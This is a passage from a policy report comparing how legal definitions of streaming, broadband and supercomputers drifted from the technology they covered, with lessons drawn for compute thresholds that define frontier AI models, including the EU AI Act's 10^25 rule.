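The government publicised a figure of 94 per cent, which adds the first two rows and so treats all 13 of the higher ratings as borderline. The 80 per cent revocation rate is less alarming than it looks, because 36 of the 53 revocations concerned only the consumer advice. The four low ratings matter most, because those errors mislead parents. If the sample was typical, the tool rated about 120 titles too low in 2018, and the Board corrected only the ones it checked. Even so, the tool mostly erred by rating titles too high, which is safer, and the Board could not realistically have rated 2,000 titles itself.

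Australia now has four approved classification tools, including one from Amazon. Australian Classification defines a tool as an interface through which "a person or artificial intelligence" can classify content, so the scheme no longer assumes a human rater.

New Zealand had a wider gap, because its 1993 Act required labels on films sold or hired in shops or shown in cinemas, but not on streaming services. The country's censors noticed this in 2017, when Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide. They created a new rating for it, recommending that under-18s watch with an adult. A 2020 amendment made ratings compulsory for commercial video on demand. A schedule to the Act names the services it covers, and the government can add others. Services may rate titles themselves with a system that the Chief Censor has approved. Listing companies by name avoids any argument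 over whether a service resembles television, but the government must update the list whenever a new one arrives. In Britain, Netflix voluntarily uses a similar program to apply BBFC ratings.

### Canada exempts the internet

Canada's Broadcasting Act of 1991 defined broadcasting in technology-neutral terms, as the transmission of programmes to the public by radio waves "or other means of telecommunication". In 1999 the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), concluded that some audio and video on the internet met this definition. It then exempted all such material from licensing, because it did not think regulation was necessary to achieve the Act's cultural aims.

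The exemption became contentious as audiences moved online. Canadian cable companies paid into a fund for domestic programmes, and groups representing actors, writers and producers wanted internet providers to pay as well. The CRTC asked the courts whether a provider was a broadcasting undertaking. In February 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that it was not, so long as it only supplied access. The Court reasoned that the Act's aims concerned what Canadians could watch and hear, and that a company with no control over programmes could not advance them. In the Radio Reference of 1932, judges had read "undertaking" broadly enough to cover both ends of a transmission, but they were deciding how to divide power between governments rather than who had to support Canadian culture.

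Canada's Parliament amended the Broadcasting Act in April 2023 with the Online Streaming Act, which created a category of online undertakings. They need no licence, but the CRTC, the broadcasting regulator, can set conditions and make them pay towards Canadian content. The most disputed question was whether the law should cover people who post videos on sites such as YouTube. The final text excludes individual users but lets the CRTC regulate some commercial uploads. In November 2023 the government directed the CRTC not to regulate social media creators.

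In June 2024 the CRTC ordered streaming services that had at least C$25 million in annual Canadian revenue and were not affiliated with a Canadian broadcaster to contribute 5 per cent of that revenue. It expected the order to raise about C$200 million a year. Apple, Amazon, Spotify and a group representing the American studios challenged the order. The Federal Court of Appeal suspended the payments in December 2024 and heard the case in June 2025. Streaming had counted as broadcasting since 1999 under a broad definition, but serious argument over what streamers owed as a result began only about 25 years later.

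### Two American definitions

Congress had not foreseen internet television in 1992, when it gave distributors of multichannel video programming certain rights, including access on fair terms to channels that cable companies own. In 1999 it added a right to good-faith bargaining with local stations. The definition of a distributor covered anyone who sells subscribers "multiple channels of video programming", and its list of examples, which included cable and satellite companies, was expressly open-ended.

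A service that sells a bundle of live channels over the internet seems to fit the statutory definition of a video distributor. In 2010, FCC staff took the provisional view that a distributor must also supply the transmission path, since the statute elsewhere describes a cable channel as a portion of the electromagnetic spectrum. In December 2014, a month after Aereo filed for bankruptcy, the FCC proposed to read "channel" as most viewers would, to mean a stream of scheduled programmes. Services such as Netflix would not have counted because they have no schedule. The FCC never adopted the proposal. The proposed reading was the more natural one, but by 2015 internet services were reaching private deals with the networks, and fewer of them needed the rights that distributor status would have given them. Some owners of local stations later asked the FCC to revive the proposal because the networks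 were negotiating with streaming companies without them.

The other definition, of a "video tape service provider", has caused far more litigation. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of the videos that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. It forbids a provider to disclose what its consumers watch, and lets each consumer claim $2,500 if it does. A provider is a business that rents, sells or delivers video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California held that this wording covered the streaming service Hulu, because Congress had wanted to protect the privacy of people's viewing whatever the format. Soon afterwards Congress amended the Act to let customers consent online to the sharing of their viewing, which Netflix wanted so that its users could post it on Facebook,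 but it did not change the definition of a provider.

Lawyers then applied the Act to any website with videos and a tracking pixel, a piece of code that reports visitors' activity to a company such as Meta, Facebook's owner. Most of these sites are free, so the dispute shifted to whether their users are "consumers", which the Act defines as renters, purchasers or subscribers "of goods or services" from a provider. Michael Salazar had signed up for an email newsletter from the National Basketball Association and watched videos on its site. In October 2024 the Second Circuit held that subscribing to the newsletter was enough to make him a consumer. Salazar had also sued Paramount over a newsletter from one of its sports sites, and in April 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled against him, holding that the goods or services must themselves be audiovisual. The Seventh Circuit has agreed with the Second,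 and the D.C. Circuit with the Sixth. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Salazar's case against Paramount.

The difficulty comes from the word "consumer", which was clear in a video shop, where the customers were the people who rented videos. The Sixth Circuit's reading keeps the Act close to that setting. On the Second Circuit's reading, a person who bought a hammer from a shop that also rented videos would be a consumer. That sounds absurd, but the Act would still protect only information about the videos that person obtained. The text supports the Second Circuit slightly better, since it says "goods or services" without qualification. The Act's coverage has become uneven in any case. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that it does not apply to cinemas, so a site that offers free clips may face claims that a cinema selling tickets to the whole film would not.

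### The dates

| Service and text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand films: EU definition of television | 1989 | June 2005: *Mediakabel* makes the starting time decisive | December 2007, by EU legislators |
| Short online videos: EU "television-like" test | December 2007 | October 2015: *New Media Online* | November 2018, by EU legislators |
| Live streams: German broadcasting treaty | 2009 | March 2017: PietSmietTV | November 2020, by the states |
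| Streamed films: Australian classification Act | 1995 | 2015: Netflix opens and the Board cannot keep up | December 2016, by the minister |
| Streamed films: New Zealand classification Act | 1993 | 2017: *13 Reasons Why* | 2020, by Parliament |
| Internet video: Canadian Broadcasting Act | 1991 | 1999: the CRTC exempts what the Act covers | April 2023, by Parliament |
| Online channel bundles: US cable law | 1992 | 2010: FCC staff require a transmission path | Not repaired |
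| Website videos: US Video Privacy Protection Act | 1988 | April 2025: appeals courts disagree on "consumer" | Supreme Court took the case in January 2026 |

The EU's first definition lasted about 16 years. The second lasted only about eight, although its drafters had asked for it to be read dynamically. The German definition also lasted about eight years, and the states took less than four years to fix it. Australia made the quickest fix, in just under two years, because Parliament had delegated the power to do so before Netflix arrived.

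The Canadian dates are the most debatable. The CRTC could fairly say that it fixed the misfit immediately in 1999 by exempting services that the Act covered unnecessarily. On that view, a different misfit developed later, when streaming companies grew large enough to compete with the broadcasters who were paying for Canadian programmes.

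## Internet access and the limits on agencies' power to reclassify

American internet providers have changed legal category four times since 2015, although Congress has not amended the definitions since 1996. The FCC reversed its interpretation three times, and then a court took the decision away from the agency. The court's reasons matter for any American law that relies on an agency to keep a definition of AI up to date.

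### Two categories

Telephone companies had been common carriers under the Communications Act since 1934. By 1980 other companies were selling computer processing over telephone lines, and the FCC decided to regulate the lines but not the processing. The Sixth Circuit traced the statutory definitions to the FCC's decision in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the case that ended the dispute over broadband.

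The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defined telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a "telecommunications service". An "information service" is the "offering of a capability" for storing, retrieving, processing or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications".

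A provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier. It must charge reasonable rates without discriminating between customers, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into a fund that supports universal service. The FCC cannot treat a provider of an information service as a common carrier and has little power over it.

The categories suited the late 1990s, when more than 90 per cent of households that went online did so by dial-up. The telephone company carried the call, and a different company usually connected the caller to the internet. In 1998 the FCC classified internet access as an information service and high-speed transmission over telephone lines as a telecommunications service, and the industry accepted both decisions. Then cable companies began to sell transmission and access together.

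### *Brand X*

In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable internet was a single, integrated information service. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the transmission part as a telecommunications service. In June 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit 6–3 in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services*. According to *Supreme Court Reinstates FCC's Decision Classifying Cable Modem Service* (2005), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Justice Thomas called the FCC's classification a "reasonable policy choice".

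Everyone agreed that a cable company used telecommunications, but they disagreed about whether it offered them. Thomas thought that "offering" could refer to either the finished product that a customer sees or the transmission that goes into it. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that bakes and delivers pizzas but says it does not offer delivery.

Thomas did not have to decide which reading was better, because of *Chevron* deference, a rule from a 1984 case. Under that rule, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. *Brand X* extended this deference by letting an agency change its reading if it explained why, and even adopt one that a court had earlier rejected, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

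### Three reversals

The classification became a political issue because of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful content or favour some websites over others. The FCC first tried to enforce it while still classifying broadband as an information service. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected those attempts in 2010 and 2014. In the second case, it held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers.

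In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the change as a permissible reading. The FCC reversed the classification in December 2017, under President Trump, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that too in 2019. Within three years the same court had approved opposite readings of the same words, as *Chevron* required. In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC made broadband a telecommunications service again, but chose not to enforce most common-carrier rules, including rate regulation.

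Two months later, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over fishing rules. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts reviewing an agency's action to decide "all relevant questions of law". He wrote that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that courts must find it. Judges may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new, but they need not follow it.

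Internet providers had already challenged the 2024 order, and the case went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court suspended the order in August and struck it down on 2 January 2025, writing that *Loper Bright* meant "we can end the FCC's vacillations". The judges did not consider themselves bound by *Brand X*, because the Supreme Court had approved only the FCC's 2002 order in that case. They held that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to retrieve information, even if it does not handle the information itself, and that broadband does this by letting customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers, for example.

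The FCC objected that this would turn the telephone into an information service too, since callers also get information from other people. The judges answered that "information" here means data stored in some medium, while a telephone company transmits what a speaker creates. That distinction works for a conversation but less well for a call to a bank's recorded menu, where the caller retrieves stored information from a third party, much as a broadband customer does. The judges treated such features as ancillary to the telephone service. Their argument from history is better, because the FCC had called internet access an information service within two years of the Act and held that view until 2015.

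The public interest groups that supported net neutrality failed to get a rehearing in March 2025. In August they decided not to go to the Supreme Court, although they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to *In re: MCP No. 185*, Law360's list of reports on the case.

### Express and implied powers to define

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* warned that courts would now decide questions such as how different one population of squirrels must be from another to count as "distinct", and what rules constrain the development of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that she probably overstated the effect on AI, because Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion confirmed that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and that courts must respect that. An agency is much more vulnerable to legal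 challenge if it claims that Congress gave it this power implicitly.

The Institute's example is a 2010 Department of Energy rule on electric motors. Congress had told the department to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", but its definition of the phrase did not settle every case. The department's rule interpreted the phrase to cover motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would probably choose whichever of the two definitions better fitted the statute. The department could still argue that the power to set standards implies the power to say what they apply to, but it would be less likely to win.

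The Sixth Circuit's ruling on mobile internet shows that even an express power to define a term has limits. In 1993 Congress made some mobile services common carriers if they connected with "the public switched network", and told the FCC to define that term by regulation. In 2015 and again in 2024, the FCC defined the network to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. The court held that the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993 and that the FCC could not change that meaning. It noted that Congress had written "the" network, not "a" network. The D.C. Circuit had accepted the FCC's definition in 2016.

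Congress could reduce this risk by choosing a term with no settled meaning. "Frontier model" has never had a precise meaning that a court could enforce, whereas engineers had used "public switched network" for years before 1993.

### A power to "update the threshold"

Suppose Congress regulated every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and told an agency to "update the threshold" as technology changed. If developers then learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the agency could lower the threshold to 10^25, because Congress gave it that job. But it might prefer to cover any model that scored high enough on a test of, for example, how much it helps people make biological weapons, regardless of its training compute.

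Under *Loper Bright* the agency would probably lose, because "the threshold" most naturally means the number in the statute, and a capability test would replace that number. The agency could reasonably argue that a threshold can be a level of performance, and that Congress presumably wanted the law to keep covering the most dangerous models. Under *Chevron* that might have been enough. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that a similar power, the FCC's authority to "modify" a requirement, allowed only moderate changes. By the same reasoning, even a new number could go too far if it was low enough to cover ordinary models.

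Broader wording might not be safe either, because of the major questions doctrine. This rule requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in 2022, when it struck down limits on power plants' carbon emissions. The Institute imagines a statute that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by whatever "technical conditions" it chooses. Ten years later, the department adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that needs little training compute. A court inclined against regulation might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large extension.

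*Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, suggests that this danger is smaller than it looked in 2024. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an emergency power to "regulate … importation" did not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, according to *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". But all six agreed that the statute's words did not cover tariffs, and an agency that can only "update the threshold" is more likely to be limited by the wording of its statute than by the doctrine.

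The nondelegation doctrine, by contrast, limits Congress, which may not hand over its power to legislate. A statute that delegates must therefore contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted standards as vague as "generally fair and equitable", and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In 2019 Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The Court upheld the FCC's universal service fund by six votes to three in June 2025 without adopting that test. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* reports that Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected an argument that Congress had to set a numerical limit. Congress could therefore probably leave the compute figure entirely to an agency,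 as long as it stated the figure's purpose.

The safest statute would name the agency, state the purpose and list the kinds of evidence the agency may use, including a model's capabilities. The EU comes close, since the European Commission can amend its compute threshold and add benchmarks. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have let a state agency change only the compute figures. The drawback of a broad power is that unelected officials decide which models the law covers.

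### How long a new rule takes

Even when an agency's power is clear, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. The Institute estimates that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

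An agency can skip the comments or the waiting period for "good cause", if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on advanced chips. The White House office can waive its own review. Congress can also shorten or remove these steps in a particular statute, or set a deadline for the final rule. But comments can improve a rule, and they give the public some say in the decision.

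### The case for a fixed meaning

Many judges are glad that agencies can no longer change the law so easily. Gorsuch, agreeing with the majority in *Loper Bright*, used broadband as an example of what was wrong with *Chevron*. Each administration had called its reading reasonable, and nobody could be sure what the law would be after the next election. He argued that large companies can keep up with such changes or lobby for new ones, but ordinary people cannot. Kagan argued in dissent that choosing between reasonable readings is often a policy decision, and that agencies answer to a president whom voters can remove.

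Gorsuch is right about broadband, since nothing in the technology explains why its classification changed in 2017 and again in 2024. But the court settled only the federal question. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, says the FCC probably cannot override them. Stability is also less valuable when a definition has to change to keep working. A compute threshold that stays the same while training methods improve will miss a growing number of dangerous models every year.

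### The dates

| Date | Decision | Category of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC order on cable internet; the Supreme Court upholds it in June 2005 | Information service |
| 2015 | FCC order; the D.C. Circuit upholds it in 2016 | Telecommunications service |
| December 2017 | FCC order; the D.C. Circuit upholds it in 2019 | Information service |
| April 2024 | FCC order; the Sixth Circuit suspends it in August | Telecommunications service |
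| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit judgment | Information service |

Congress adopted the definitions in February 1996. The first clear misfit came in 2002, when the FCC had to choose one category for a service that combined transmission with access. The Sixth Circuit settled the matter in January 2025, so the repair took about 23 years. This counts as a repair only if the judges chose the right category. Anyone who thinks that a broadband company mainly carries data would say that the misfit remains and that Congress will have to fix it.

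## Export limits on supercomputers set by processing speed

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-improving technology with a numerical limit. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export a computer to many countries if its calculated speed exceeded a set limit. The government raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 it stopped using the unit it had measured speed in.

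### What the controls were for

During the Cold War, a committee of Western governments restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. By the 1990s the main worry was weapons programmes. A fast computer helps engineers design smaller nuclear warheads and simulate explosions, so a country needs fewer tests and can hide its progress more easily. But McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, that simulations also depend on secret data from real tests, and that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules.

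An export official cannot know what a buyer will do with a computer, so the rules used speed as a proxy for military usefulness. Speed was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the machine's design, without having to run it, using a formula called composite theoretical performance, which combined the top calculating rates of its processors. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a handbook from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a rating had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number.

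In 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies, in the first tier, could buy almost anything, and countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most arguments were about the third tier, some 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

### Seven rises in ten years

The first two limits in the table defined a supercomputer. The later limits apply to civilian buyers in the third tier, with the lower limit for military buyers in brackets.

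| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | First limit in the series |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000) | Officials expected to lose control of slower machines by about 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500) | Pentium machines with eight and four processors, due by mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (12,500) | Industry forecasts for the next six months |
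| August 2000 | 28,000 for all | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS, due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton thought the controls lacked a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Itanium processors, due in early 2002 |

The limit rose 974-fold in about ten years, or roughly one doubling a year. It changed every 17 months on average, but not at all for three and a half years after January 1996, and then four times in 18 months.

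Ordinary processors improved more slowly than that. Intel's 733 MHz Pentium III was rated at 1,710 MTOPS in October 1999, and most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, so their speed doubled every two to three years. The limit rose faster because officials also began to treat machines with more chips as ordinary. The 1999 limit allowed for eight chips of 1,750 MTOPS each, and the 2002 limit allowed for 32 chips of about 6,500 each. The limit rose 15-fold, although each chip was less than four times as fast.

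Nearly all the later reasons in the table concern which computers buyers could get rather than how those computers could be misused. This was partly deliberate, because a limit on machines that anyone can buy elsewhere costs American companies sales and protects nobody. But the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that officials often had little evidence that the machines were widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the forecast behind the 190,000 limit with the ten companies named as future makers of 32-processor Itanium servers, and found that only Unisys was producing one. The Commerce Department had acted after a letter from an industry coalition, without doing a formal study of its own.

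The same audit found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. In 2001 the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. The speed a weapons designer needs does not double every year, so a limit that rises with the market soon exceeds that speed. Defence officials admitted that the limit had been based on the market and on what they thought they could control.

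### The Power Macintosh G4

The most famous mismatch between these limits and the technology involved a desktop computer. Congress grew worried about third-tier sales after 16 IBM machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997 it passed a defence act that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Four government departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence.

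Apple began selling the Power Macintosh G4 in the autumn of 1999. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists the 400 MHz version of its processor at 2,469 MTOPS. AMD's Athlon, a chip for ordinary PCs, also exceeded the limit, at 2,130 MTOPS, while the Pentium III stayed below it. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* reports that Apple co-founder Steve Jobs boasted that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations". A television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks and called Pentium PCs harmless.

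Jobs exaggerated, because under the *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security), a civilian in Moscow or Beijing could still buy a G4 without a licence if the exporter gave notice first. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the policy likewise said that the law had not stopped exports and only gave the government a chance to review them. But each notice required nearly all the information in a licence application, and the exporter had to file a report after the shipment. This burden was modest for the sale of a supercomputer but heavy for a product sold in ordinary shops. Dan Hoydysh, testifying to the Senate for a coalition of computer companies, said that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in Russia or China and that IBM had the same trouble with its Aptiva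 home computers (*Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, 2000).

The government already knew the number was out of date. In July 1999, before the G4 went on sale, President Clinton decided to raise the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS, because exports of machines up to that speed had become impossible to control. The Commerce Department raised the civilian licence limit within days. It did not have to invite comments first, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs. But under the 1997 act, a new notice level could take effect only 180 days after the President had justified it in a report to Congress. The G4 therefore stayed above the notice level until 23 January 2000.

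Hoydysh noted that Congress had only 30 days to review the removal of a weapon, such as a missile or a tank, from the list of controlled arms. The wait for computers was so long that a later change could be announced before an earlier one took effect. A notice level of 28,000, sent to Congress in August 2000, took effect on 26 February 2001, a month after the President announced a licence limit of 85,000. Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* quotes Hoydysh as saying that even changes every six months barely kept pace with new products. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

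The reports to Congress had some value because the GAO audited them and showed how weak the government's reasoning was. The 1997 act required each report to cover foreign availability, all military uses at the new speed and their effect on national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses up to 28,000 MTOPS. But the act allowed the President's officials to raise the limit after a waiting period even if the report was inadequate.

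### Many cheap machines

The limit applied to individual computers. During the 1990s, researchers learned to link ordinary computers with a network and special software to work on one problem together. An advisory committee told the Commerce Department in May 1999 that people had built such clusters from readily available parts, with a performance of about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit was 28,000 MTOPS when GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* appeared in December 2000. By then, a research centre in Bangalore, India, a third-tier country, already had a cluster. A cluster could be built entirely from machines too slow to require a licence.

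The GAO concluded that the controls could not stop a country from obtaining high-performance computing, and that raising the limit to 70,000 would not help. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made control of fast computers impossible, but the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had told the GAO that building a cluster was easier than running one, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. So the controls probably still made work harder for some weapons designers, but the limit no longer reflected the computing performance they could get.

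MTOPS was also a poor way to rank individual machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory, which often determines its actual speed. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips had been designed to do quickly for sound and video, so an ordinary PC's rating could double with little improvement at scientific work. It underrated vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers.

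### A stale number and a stale unit

A limit can go out of date in two ways. Its number is stale when the unit still ranks things sensibly but the threshold is in the wrong place, as with the G4, where raising the number fixed the problem. Its unit is stale when no number would work, because the unit ranks things in the wrong order or leaves out what matters. In late 2000, the rules covered a single machine of 30,000 MTOPS but missed a 70,000 MTOPS cluster built from slower machines. Raising the threshold above 30,000 would have released the single machine and still missed the cluster.

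An outdated limit and a poor unit of measurement are easy to confuse because both first show up as a misclassified product. Raising the limit is also easier than replacing the unit. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls in 1995, but the government raised the limit six more times before replacing the unit. One obstacle was that the 1997 act referred by name to composite theoretical performance, the measure expressed in MTOPS, and the Commerce Department told the GAO in 2002 that only a new statute could replace it. Another was the lack of an agreed alternative. One suggestion was to count processors, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was.

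In December 2005 the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses, agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it in April. The Bureau relied on the act's procedure for adjusting the old level, which required a report to Congress at least 60 days ahead. The President had sent one on 3 February. This is hard to reconcile with what the department had said in 2002. It also resembles the hypothetical case of an agency using its power to "update the threshold" to change the test itself.

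The new measure counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers, the long numbers that scientific work needs. An exporter multiplies each processor's top rate by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, then adds up the results. The total is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the limit was 0.75. A 2.6 GHz Opteron, an ordinary chip of the time, did two operations per cycle, so it rated 2.6 × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00156. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 of these chips and a specially designed network rated about 1.6, more than twice the limit.

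If a buyer linked the same 1,024 chips by Ethernet, the usual office network, the exporter counted only the fastest single computer in the group. With four chips per computer, the count was 0.006. The Bureau had corrected the ranking of individual machines but left out ordinary clusters, as it had under MTOPS. It did so knowingly, and set the limit at 0.75 partly because China already had clusters among the world's fastest computers. This makes sense if the aim is to control only what can be controlled, but it also means the measure does not show how much computing power a country has.

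A limit can go out of date even after regulators change the unit of measurement. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011. Old limits can also remain in the rules unnoticed. In 2006 the Bureau found a figure of 500 MTOPS in a provision on processing licences that officials had "repeatedly overlooked". Another control started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, and the Bureau converted it to the new unit.

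### Comparison with training compute

A compute threshold for AI, such as Europe's 10^25 operations or the American 10^26, resembles a limit in MTOPS. Both count arithmetic because it is easier to measure than danger, and both let a company work out in advance whether it will be covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and that such definitions are especially likely to drift from their purpose. MTOPS was likewise a proxy for what a computer could do, which was a proxy for harm.

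The biggest difference is that a computer's speed is a property of the good being sold, while training compute describes how a model was made. An inspector can open the machine, count the processors and check the rating against the manufacturer's specifications, even years after the sale. A finished model is a file of numbers with no reliable record of how many operations produced them, so a regulator has to depend on the records of the developer or the data centre. If someone copies the file to another country, the total does not change, but nobody there can check it.

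Clustering is less of a problem for a compute threshold. Developers already train large models on thousands of linked chips, and the threshold counts all their operations, whichever machine did them. Its weakness is that training methods improve, so developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Lowering the threshold would not fully fix this, because it would also catch weaker models from developers with less efficient methods.

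The pressure to update the two kinds of limit also differs. The MTOPS limit became outdated mostly by covering too much, so Apple, IBM and Intel had a strong reason to complain, and their coalition prompted at least one of the increases. A compute threshold that misses dangerous models doesn't burden developers, so they have no reason to ask for a lower one. If cheaper computing instead brings many harmless models above the threshold, developers will probably complain as strongly as Apple did.

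### The dates

| Definition | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number: notice above 2,000 MTOPS | November 1997 | Autumn 1999: Power Macintosh G4 | January 2000, by the President, after 180 days before Congress |
| The unit: MTOPS | August 1991 | May 1999: clusters of 70,000 MTOPS | April 2006, in part, by the Bureau of Industry and Security |

The speed threshold lasted about two years before it needed repair, and the repair took a few months, the fastest in any of the cases so far. The unit used to measure speed lasted almost eight years and took another seven to repair. These figures date the unit's misfit from the clusters because they were working machines that the rules had missed, whereas the 1995 study was an expert judgement about the measure. If the misfit were dated from the study, the unit would have lasted four years and taken more than ten to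 repair.

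## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which AI models need the closest supervision, and it lets the developer dispute the result.

The European Commission drafted the Act in 2021 as a law on AI systems, with duties that depended on how risky a system's use was. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They agreed on the Act in December 2023 and adopted it in June 2024. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under it since 2 August 2026.

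The AI Act requires every provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must protect the model against cyberattack too. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

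### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can rebut the presumption but has to supply the evidence.

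The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which according to the law firm Paul, Weiss include the size of the model and its dataset, its training compute, and the kinds of data it handles.

Finally, the Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a rule it makes under power given by a statute. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, makes this a duty, since the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". It may also add benchmarks. This power is much clearer than the hypothetical American authority to "update the threshold" discussed earlier, and a court is unlikely to stop the Commission from using it.

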